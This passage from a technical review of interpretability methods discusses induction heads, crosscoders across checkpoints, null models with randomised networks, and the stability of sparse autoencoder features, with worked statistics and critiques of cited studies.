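Later work supports a narrower claim, that induction heads contribute to copying from context. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong induction heads in all eight small models it examined and tested their contribution by comparing the effects of ablating them with those of ablating random heads. Ablating the MLP in the same layer had a comparable or larger effect. The broader claim has less support, partly because "in-context learning" also means picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which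 Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. In models with more than a billion weights, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads hurt few-example accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads hurt it much more. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, however, induction heads mattered more in all but the smaller models, so the two studies were partly measuring different things.

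In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model must learn to copy before it can learn tasks from examples in its prompt. They left out of the training loss every token that a model could predict by copying what had followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair, which was 31.7% of tokens. Their billion-weight model was then 66% less accurate than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, and the sudden change in its training disappeared. Yet it learned tasks whose answers it couldn't copy at about the same time as the ordinary model. On 34 such tasks, its average accuracy was 19.5%, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. When none of the examples in the prompt shared the right answer, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. The main comparison rests on one run of each kind, but it is strong evidence that learning such tasks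 doesn't depend on learning to copy, even though the two coincide in ordinary training.

This coincidence recurs in models of many sizes, but each additional size adds little independent evidence, because models with the same training settings tend to form induction heads at the same point. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that batch size and context length predict when the heads form, whatever the size of the model. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that in a minimal model, the time needed grows with the square of the context length. Architecture can also affect how many induction heads form. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a dedicated copying component. In one test, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models,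 and copied better.

### One dictionary for several checkpoints

It is harder to follow thousands of features whose roles nobody knows in advance. A researcher could train a separate sparse autoencoder at every checkpoint, but would then have to match features between dictionaries, and retrained autoencoders disagree even about the same activations. A crosscoder avoids the matching by learning one dictionary for several checkpoints. For each token it takes the activations $h_c$ from every checkpoint *c* and computes a single set of feature activations:

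$$z = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c W_{\text{enc}}^{c}\,h_c + b_{\text{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_c = W_{\text{dec}}^{c}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}^{c}$$

Each feature has one activation but a separate decoder direction for each checkpoint. Training minimizes the total reconstruction error plus a penalty on each feature's activation multiplied by the lengths of its directions. A feature contributes almost nothing at a checkpoint where its direction has almost no length.

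In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of three models with about a billion weights each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "have" over "has" after "The octopi". They chose checkpoints where accuracy or activations had changed noticeably, which for Pythia came after 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Pythia's accuracy rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, and then stayed level.

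To find out when a feature matters, Bayazit and colleagues estimate its indirect effect (IE), which is how far ablating the feature would shift the model's preference from the correct verb towards the wrong one. The relative indirect effect expresses this as a share of the feature's total across checkpoints:

$$\text{RelIE}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

The following Pythia features come from a crosscoder with three checkpoints.

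| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The word fragment "man" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, mainly in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Early in training, many of the important features detected particular word fragments. Features for grammatical categories became more important later. Among the hundred features with the largest effects, most of those that mattered at 4 billion tokens still mattered at 286 billion. But many others were specific to one of these two checkpoints, even though accuracy hardly changed between them. In the multilingual model BLOOM, features common to several languages partly replaced features for single languages. This was clearest for languages written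 in the Latin script. Most of the features Hindi shared with the other languages concerned punctuation and brackets.

The measure ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at the next would look constant. The effects are also estimated from gradients rather than measured by ablation. Bayazit and colleagues checked the estimates by ablating the top features, and the relative indirect effect usually tracked the results better than the lengths of the decoder directions did, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.32 in one comparison. The reconstruction also gets worse for later checkpoints, which is a more serious problem. Replacing the real activations with reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens, 0.16 at 4 billion and 0.54 at 286 billion, so the dictionary probably misses more of what the final model does. And we can't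 tell from three checkpoints whether the "man" feature lost its role once or many times in between.

### How the loss responds to changes in the weights

Another approach starts from the weights and needs no dictionary of features. Suppose a network has only two weights, *x* and *y*, and training has brought both to zero. If the loss nearby is *x*² + *y*², the settings with a loss below a small amount ε form a disc whose area is proportional to ε. If the loss is only *x*², *y* can vary freely, and within a fixed range of *y* the area is proportional to the square root of ε. The local learning coefficient is the exponent of ε, which is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second. Roughly, it measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. If it changes during training, the network has probably moved to a solution of different complexity, even if the loss has barely changed.

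A susceptibility relates one component of the network to the prediction of one token. Researchers sample many small changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the loss low. They then calculate a covariance, a measure of whether two quantities rise and fall together:

$$\chi = -\,\text{Cov}\big(\Delta L_C,\; \ell - L\big)$$

Here $\Delta L_C$ is the rise in the overall loss when only component *C* changes, ℓ is the loss on the chosen token and *L* is the average loss. A negative susceptibility means that changes to the component that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on this token by more than the average, so the component probably helps to predict it. A positive susceptibility suggests that the component lowers the token's probability. Apart from a scaling factor, the susceptibility approximates how fast the component's local learning coefficient would change if the token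 became slightly more common in the data.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, calculated susceptibilities for a model with 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. This gives each token in its context sixteen numbers, one per head. They plotted the tokens in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together, and compared the plots at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900. The plots are long and thin because one direction, roughly whether the heads together promote or suppress a token, accounts for over 95% of the variation. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the shape thickened as tokens that the model could predict by induction moved away from the others.

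Earlier studies had dated the induction circuit in this model to about the same period, which is some reassurance that the method works. But the exact date depends on the measure. Scores based on the heads' attention and on in-context learning changed mostly between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the connection between the circuit's two kinds of heads had been strengthening in the weights since about step 2,000. The choice of test items can also affect the timing. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) selected attention heads with one set of items and evaluated them with another. Swapping the two sets moved a crossover in the heads' behaviour from 630 billion training tokens to 1.68 trillion.

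The plots also showed a previously unreported structure that Wang and colleagues call a "spacing fin". It is made up of space characters that follow other spaces, ordered by how many spaces came before. These characters had separated from the main body by step 9,000 and later formed the fin. Wang and colleagues think the model has developed a way of counting spaces, probably spread over many heads, but they can't yet explain how it works. A similar fin appeared with other seeds. Counting spaces could well help a model predict the layout of computer code. But the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, leaves many spaces as separate tokens, and Wang and colleagues think this probably makes the fin more prominent. UMAP can also distort large distances, so an ablation would be a more useful test of the finding than another plot.

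### Patterns and abilities that fade

A pattern or ability present at one checkpoint may be gone at a later one. In-context learning, for example, is transient if a model starts answering from its prompt and later stops. Something similar happened in Şahin and colleagues' model with the reduced incentive to copy, whose accuracy at repeating passages of ordinary text rose early in training and then declined. But even at its best, the model predicted a repeated passage no better than it had initially predicted passages it was seeing for the first time. The rise therefore probably came from getting better at predicting English in general, and the decline from learning to avoid repetition. Someone who saw only the peak checkpoint might have credited the model with an ability to copy that it hardly had.

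An ability can also persist while the components behind it change. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads and lost their induction behaviour as the new role developed, while no head changed in the other direction. They speculate that induction makes the more complex function-vector mechanism easier to learn. In a small transformer that learned to label items from examples in its context, *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found that the first layer's heads contributed directly to the output early in training. By the end of training, removing this direct contribution reduced accuracy only from 99.99% to 99.98%.

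In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models interpret ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M, the smallest model of its family, two attention heads in the third layer paid increasing attention to the adjective as the model improved. Ablating the first head did the most damage early in training, and ablating the second did the most damage later, a change the paper calls "passing the baton". Ablations at a single checkpoint would have given a misleading picture of at least one of the heads.

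### Coinciding with an ability without explaining it

Rivière and Trott's experiments also show that a close match in timing can establish little. They scored each model by how well the distances between its representations of a word explained people's ratings of how related the word's meanings were. Changes in some heads' attention accounted for up to 77% of the variation in this score over training. But when the phrase was changed to "friendly sort of lamb", the second head in Pythia-14M attended mainly to "of". It had largely been attending to the previous word, which was always the adjective in the original sentences. The first head still attended to the adjective, but neither head generalised properly to sentences in which a verb determines the meaning.

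In Pythia-410M, which has sixteen times as many attention heads, some heads passed all these tests. But ablating six of the best candidates lowered the score, averaged over layers, by only about 0.001 more than ablating control heads did. In the layer where the model did best, it made no detectable difference. Other heads may have compensated, but even then the development of these six can't by itself explain much of the model's improvement.

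Even a pattern that survives to the end of training may have little use. The finished modular addition network had six strong frequencies in its first layer of weights, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The sixth was just as periodic as the others, and weight decay had not removed it after 40,000 epochs.

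## Comparisons with untrained networks and random tools

Following a pattern through training shows when it formed, but researchers first have to pick it out from thousands of features, neurons and heads. With so many candidates, a few will seem to match almost any property by luck, and others will match it in every network of the same design, trained or not. Researchers can check for both by repeating their analysis in a setting where the learned structure can't be present.

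### Chance findings among thousands of features

Suppose a researcher tests 10,000 sparse autoencoder (SAE) features for a link with positive film reviews. For each feature she calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing a link at least this strong if the feature has nothing to do with the reviews. She counts every feature with a p-value below 0.05 as a finding. If none of the features has a real link, about 500 will still pass this threshold. If 200 features have a real link and all of them pass, about 490 of the other 9,800 will pass too, so about 71% of the findings will be false.

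*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a famous demonstration of this error. In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. The 2025 paper reports a similar result for an untrained version of the language model BERT with random weights. Some directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences at the 5% level.

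The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 10,000 features, a finding needs a p-value below 0.000005. This keeps the chance of even one false finding under 5%, but it discards many weaker links that are real. Other methods, most often the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, instead limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

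Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied a newer method of this kind to SAE features. For every feature, a program generates an artificial copy called a knockoff. The knockoffs imitate the way the real features correlate with one another, but the program makes them without using the labels. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the real features and the knockoffs together. If it gives feature *j* the weight $\beta_j$ and the knockoff the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the feature's score is

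$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is interchangeable with its knockoff, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features that score below −*t* is therefore an estimate of how many worthless features score above *t*. For a false discovery rate of *q*, the method selects every feature that scores at least *t*, using the smallest *t* for which

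$$\frac{N_{\text{low}}(t) + 1}{N_{\text{high}}(t)} \le q$$

Here $N_{\text{low}}(t)$ is the number of features that score −*t* or lower, and $N_{\text{high}}(t)$ is the number that score *t* or higher.

Enkhbayar used an SAE with 32,768 features on the third layer of Pythia-70M, together with 4,096 sentences from film reviews. The method needs more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With *q* = 0.1, the method selected 129 of them, at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158, because 12/129 is under 0.1 and 13/129 is over.

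Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 features carry information about sentiment and that the rest do not. The second conclusion doesn't follow, because the method limits false findings among the selected features but not the number of real ones it misses. He also treats strongly negative scores as a sign that features are misleading, although the method relies on uninformative features getting negative scores by chance. The limit on false findings is only approximate here, because it assumes that the activations follow a bell curve, and one of the three highest-scoring features was zero on about 95% of inputs. The study covers one small model and one random seed.

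Even a perfect correction would remove only coincidences caused by sampling. A feature for water could easily pass the knockoff test on the bird classifier's training photographs, because water really is correlated with the label there. A feature could also pass in an untrained network if its random weights happen to preserve the relevant information in the input.

### Repeating the analysis on randomised networks

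*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a test for that last case. The researcher runs the whole analysis on the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy. She then runs the same analysis from scratch on *B* networks with randomised weights and calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomised networks that score at least as high}}{B + 1}$$

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 networks. With 20 randomised networks, it would come first with a probability of 1/21, or 0.048, so 20 are enough for a result below 0.05 if the trained network beats them all. If one of them matches it, *p* rises to 2/21, or 0.095. With 100 randomised networks, *p* can be as low as 0.0099. The 1 in the numerator counts the trained network itself. Without it, *p* would be zero for a trained network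 that beat just two randomised ones.

The test works best with one score per layer or per network. Testing 10,000 features separately with a Bonferroni correction would take 199,999 randomised networks. Individual features also can't be compared across networks, because feature 500 in one network's dictionary has no counterpart in another's.

The paper lists several ways to build a null model besides full randomisation. It recommends that researchers report which one they used, because each is suited to a different question.

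| What changes | What stays the same | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | The architecture and the input | Would an untrained network of this design give the same result? |
| All weights except the embeddings | The learned vector for each token | Is the pattern already in the embeddings? |
| The weights of one block of layers | The rest of the network | Does the pattern depend on what this block learned? |
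| The axes, by a random rotation of the activations | All distances and angles | Does the pattern depend on particular axes, such as single neurons? |
| The labels, by shuffling | The network and its activations | Would the method find a link with meaningless labels? |
| The amount of training, by using an earlier checkpoint | The architecture, data and seed | Did the pattern need the rest of training? |

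A null model is useful only if it destroys what the claim is about. A linear probe can usually compensate for a rotation of the activations, so it will do just as well after the rotation whether or not the pattern means anything. But the same rotation is a good test of a claim that a particular neuron detects French. Several of these checks take little compute even for large models. For example, a researcher can rotate the activations or shuffle the labels without retraining the network, using activations she has already recorded.

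### What probes read from random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that by 2019, studies had found that probes could read information accurately even from randomised embeddings. That year, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to test the probe itself. They gave each word an arbitrary label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so any success comes from the probe's ability to memorise. A probe that does much better on the real task than on the control task is more informative than one that does well on both.

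*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applied its own test to three probing tasks, each time with 100 randomised networks. In the first task, a probe classified film reviews as positive or negative using the average of BERT's activations over each of 1,000 sentences. Every layer of the trained network beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer differed significantly from the randomised networks at the 5% level, meaning that for each layer at least five of the hundred randomised networks did as well as the trained one. The trained network's advantage grew in the later layers. The randomised networks probably did well because they still give "awful" and "wonderful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which vectors go with which reviews.

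The second task was to identify parts of speech in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the randomised networks, and their advantage over those networks was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. The other layers may still hold plenty of grammatical information, but much of it comes from the words themselves, since "the" is an article in every sentence, and it survives passing through random layers. The comparison measures how much the trained network adds to the information already in the words.

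Testing twelve layers involves multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would require a *p* below about 0.004, which no layer can reach with only 100 randomised networks. Under the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, layers with the smallest possible *p* would count as significant if there were at least three of them.

In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations that their names produced in Pythia-160M. The null model kept the trained embeddings and randomised everything above them. The score was *R*², the share of the variation in the coordinates that the probe explained. The embeddings alone gave about 0.45, and randomised layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the end of the network. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 times the typical variation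 in the null results. The later layers therefore add some information, but most of what the probe reads was already in the embeddings. Training produced those embeddings too, so this null model tests only what the layers above them contribute.

### Explaining the features of random networks

Heap and colleagues made the most extensive comparison for SAE features, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of each trained model and of three random versions of it. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight with random noise that matched the average and spread of each trained weight matrix. The third was the same but kept the trained embeddings. As a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred.

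They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B describe each one from the passages that activated it most. They then gave the same model passages with some tokens marked, and had it judge from the description whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

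For the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, and for the largest the scores overlapped. Only the control with inconsistent token vectors stayed near 0.5 throughout. The scores therefore seem to depend largely on whether a token has the same vector each time it occurs. They also depended little on the quality of the SAE. On the billion-weight model, SAEs with very small dictionaries and only four active features per token rebuilt the activations much less accurately than the standard ones, yet their descriptions scored about as well.

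One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activation that fell on each token *t* in its top passages, and then the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random models it was generally lower and did not rise in the same way. One feature in a random network responded to the fragment "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and the surname "Dovlatov". A feature in the eighth layer of the trained model responded to "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

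High entropy alone isn't a sign of meaning, since the control with inconsistent vectors had the highest entropy. In the random networks, features that responded to many tokens tended to have poor descriptions, while some features in the trained network responded to many tokens and still had good ones. These features are hard to detect from an average score because many others respond to one token and are easy to describe. If a trained network scores no better than a random one, the researcher may have chosen a score that doesn't measure the difference between them.

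Heap and colleagues themselves raise a reasonable reply to these results: an SAE isn't making a mistake if it finds sparse structure that a random network has preserved from its input. Suppose the input is a sum of a few active features, *x* = *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the features' directions and *z* says how active each one is. A random layer that multiplies *x* by a matrix *W* produces

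$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

The directions have changed, but the same few features are active to the same degree, and an SAE may be able to find them again.

Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues tested the idea by passing artificial data through a small random network. They built some inputs from 512 sparse features in 256 dimensions, and others from noise with the same average and spread but no such features. Before the data passed through the network, SAEs needed much less activity to describe the structured inputs than to describe the noise equally well. Afterward, the difference almost disappeared because the noise had become easier to describe too. Random networks can therefore preserve sparse structure in their inputs, but they can also make noise look sparsely structured. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

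Research on chess gives some support to the reply. Heap and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. They suggest that concepts in language are already rare and separate in the text, whereas a useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be so clearly separated in the input. A random network would then have little of this structure to pass on. If this is right, the SAE features of a random language model are real, but they reflect the text rather than anything the network learned.

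### Random dictionaries on a trained network

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the tool. In one baseline, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the encoder's detectors. In another, they fixed the detectors and trained the directions and activation thresholds. In the "soft-frozen" baseline, each direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting direction had to stay at 0.8 or more. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

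The following results are for a BatchTopK SAE with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B model. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. For the probe score, the researchers chose the single feature that best indicated a concept, such as a person's profession, and trained a probe on it alone. The editing score comes from swapping feature activations between two inputs. A good edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

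| SAE | Explained variance | Probe on one feature | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic descriptions of the features were accurate 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Guessing would give 50%. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that current metrics aren't enough to establish that an SAE has found meaningful features.

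The word "match" is too strong. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of the 30 on the probe test and 20 of the 30 on editing, even though each comparison used only three runs. In the first two rows of the table, the soft-frozen SAE leaves about 45% more of the variation unexplained, although the gap in explained variance looks small.

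The soft-frozen SAE isn't very random either. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the region that the SAE's directions can reach, but this rules out only close alignment. If a starting direction *r* is at right angles to a real feature *f*, the rule still allows the direction 0.8*r* + 0.6*f*, which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen SAE can therefore learn a good deal, so its good results are weak evidence that random directions are enough. The fully frozen directions are a fairer test, and they did much worse on explained variance and on editing.

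They did well on the probe test, though. Korznikov and colleagues argue convincingly that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will line up with almost any concept by chance. This is the multiple-comparisons problem again, so a high score for the best feature in a large dictionary is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

The editing test has a different weakness. On the language model Llama 3 8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance, and its probe did no better than guessing. Yet it scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. The editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that changes nothing can probably score close to 0.5. We can therefore learn little about either trained or frozen SAEs from the small gap between them on this model.

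### Planted features

Nobody knows which features a real language model has, so Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as the true features, and made each data point by adding together 20 of them on average. They then trained four types of SAE with room for exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time. A true feature counted as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

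When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features; BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to its strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. In a more realistic version, where a few features were common and most were rare, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

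An SAE can therefore rebuild activations fairly well with the wrong features, and even a good one may miss rare features. The test is artificial because the planted features occur independently, unlike real concepts. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where its frozen versions again performed almost as well as the trained one.

In a smaller study, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) found a similar result. Bal trained a tiny network to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions, and it represented 22 of them well and dropped the rest. Bal then trained SAEs on the network's activations. An SAE that allowed 4 active features per input recovered all 22, while one that allowed 13 recovered only 11% of them. The second SAE's reconstruction error was about 34 times smaller, so a researcher choosing by reconstruction error would have picked the SAE that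 recovered fewer features.

Bal also questions the usual criterion for recovering a feature, which compares directions in the decoder even though the encoder decides when a feature is active. Bal checked whether each matched SAE feature was ever active when the planted feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 never were, compared with 17 of 22 in a degraded one.

Some of these failures come from how the network stores its features. It often uses opposite directions, such as (1, 0) and (−1, 0), for two features that rarely occur together. Many researchers ignore the sign of the cosine similarity, so an SAE feature along (1, 0) seems to match both perfectly. But when the second planted feature is present, the SAE's detector computes a negative sum, which the ReLU sets to zero. In the degraded SAE, which lets only a few features be active at once, other features also displaced the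 right one.

This is one author's work on a toy network, and the proportions probably don't carry over to large models. Bal also ran a small check on a published SAE for GPT-2. Of 83 concepts, 7 had a matching feature, and 1 of those 7 features was never active. These numbers are too small to estimate a rate. A handful of SAE features were also the closest match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which suggests that being the "closest match" can mean very little.

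### Weak baselines and learned patterns

A comparison with a null model is more informative when the null model is harder to beat. Random guessing is the weakest standard, and BERT's sentiment probes beat it easily in every layer. Heap and colleagues' control with inconsistent token vectors is also weak, since the random networks beat it too. If they had used no other baseline, the feature for "lat" would have looked like evidence of learning. The scale of the weights can also matter. The networks they randomised with the original spread of weights behaved more like the trained models than the networks from before the first training step did, particularly at larger sizes. A researcher who compared the trained models only with the networks from before training might have mistaken effects of weight size for effects of learning. Agreement between repeated training runs also needs a baseline.

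A pattern can be meaningful even if it fails to beat a demanding null model. For example, a trained network may make good use of part-of-speech information available directly from the words, even if a random network preserves that information equally well.

Beating such a null model shows that training made a difference, but training also produces patterns the network hardly uses. The largely unused sixth frequency in the modular addition network would pass the randomised-network test, because networks with random weights would very rarely have anything as regular. The bird classifier's water detector would pass too, although it is a shortcut. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls removing the false positives this test catches "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations of the same network can all clear it.

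## Repetition across training runs and models

A pattern that is stronger in a trained network than in an untrained one may still be an accident of one training run. To check, researchers can train a new sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the same network, retrain the network itself with a new seed, or look for the pattern in a network with a different architecture. Retraining the SAE shows how much a feature depends on the tool, and retraining the network shows how much a pattern depends on the random initial weights and data order. Testing a different architecture also shows whether the pattern is a quirk of one design.

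### Retraining the dictionary

In 2025, Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. They matched features one to one between two SAEs, using both the encoder and decoder vectors. Comparing two SAEs can show that a feature failed to reappear, but not how often it would reappear over many training runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured this by training 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active on any one token. All 96 SAEs received the same billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their initial weights. One SAE served as the anchor, and the other *N* = 95 were the repetitions. For feature *i* of the anchor, with decoder direction $e_i^{(0)}$, the estimated reappearance probability is

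$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\Big\{\max_j \cos\big(e_i^{(0)},\, e_j^{(k)}\big) \ge 0.7\Big\}$$

The term in the sum equals 1 if any feature's direction in SAE number *k* has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of feature *i*, and 0 otherwise. A feature that reappears in 38 of the 95 SAEs therefore has an estimated probability of 0.40, with a standard error of about 0.05. Gerasimov and colleagues call a feature stable if its probability is at least 0.95, and unstable if it is at most 0.05. A stable feature therefore has to reappear in at least 91 of the 95 SAEs, because 90/95 is only 0.947, and an unstable one can reappear in at most 4.

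The average probability was about 0.75, and most features were near one end of the scale or the other. In the paper's comparison of SAE types, 52.2% of the features were stable and 9.8% were unstable. A second table, for what seems to be the same setting, gives 44.7% and 8.0%. The average of 0.75 corresponds to Paulo and Belrose's 30%, since both describe the chance of finding a feature again in one other dictionary. But Paulo and Belrose used a larger network, eight times as many features and a stricter criterion, so the two results don't contradict each other.

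Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among features with good automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of descriptions of unstable features and 32% of those of stable ones. A typical unstable feature responded to words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable one responded to "no longer" and similar expressions.

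Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group matters by masking features, which means setting their activations to zero before the SAE reconstructs GPT-2's activations. Unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, so the team masked four unstable features for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference in frequency. Masking the unstable features still hardly changed the explained variance, while masking the stable ones reduced it much more. The next-token loss followed the same pattern when the team put the masked reconstructions back into GPT-2. Part of the difference may arise because stable features are more likely to have very large activations. The experiment measures how much the SAE's reconstruction depends on each group, which is only indirect evidence of what GPT-2 uses.

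### When the subspace recurs but its features do not

An unstable feature is not necessarily noise, because two dictionaries can describe the same region of activation space with different axes. Suppose one SAE has features along the three axes of a three-dimensional space: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another has features along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). These directions also have length one and are at right angles to each other, so either set can describe every point in the space. Yet the highest cosine similarity between a feature of one set and a feature of the other is ⅔, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so none of the features count as having reappeared.

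Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. They estimated the effective rank of the directions of stable and unstable features, which is roughly the number of dimensions each group fills, with thinly filled dimensions counting for less. Unstable features filled about 59–65% of the 768 available dimensions, and stable features about 80%. The main dimensions of the unstable features in one SAE accounted for about as much of the unstable features in another SAE as in the first. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features by their directions in one SAE worked about as well in another.

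The unstable region is still large. A random subspace with 480 of the 768 dimensions would contain, on average, 62% of any direction's squared length. Agreement between the SAEs is therefore more informative for the few leading dimensions, where little overlap would occur by chance.

A synthetic model shows that shared low-dimensional regions are enough to cause this kind of instability. Gerasimov and colleagues made 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in generic directions, and the other twenty lay in a single plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the eighty generic features. The features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time and matched the planted ones poorly, although the subspace these features covered was more similar across seeds than expected by chance. The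 team notes that this doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

A feature's failure to recur is therefore weak evidence that the network has no structure there, but better evidence that researchers shouldn't treat that direction as a unit of meaning. The unstable feature for "Tor" may be one of many possible axes through a region that GPT-2 uses for word beginnings. If so, it would be better to study the region than the feature.

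On a GPT-2 with random weights, the proportion of stable features fell sharply, and most features were unstable over a wide range of matching thresholds, even though automatic descriptions could still score highly. Heap and colleagues suggest that SAEs trained on random networks may find real sparse structure that survives from the text. If the SAEs reliably recovered such structure, different seeds should tend to produce the same features. They did not here, but the test covers only one network and one type of SAE, and real features may be present without being recoverable.

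### Dictionary types and the amount of data

The proportion of stable features depends heavily on how the SAE enforces sparsity. The table shows results for SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. BatchTopK limits the total number of active features across a batch of tokens, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work under several limits, and JumpReLU learns a separate activation threshold for each feature.

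| SAE type | Active features per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an activity penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

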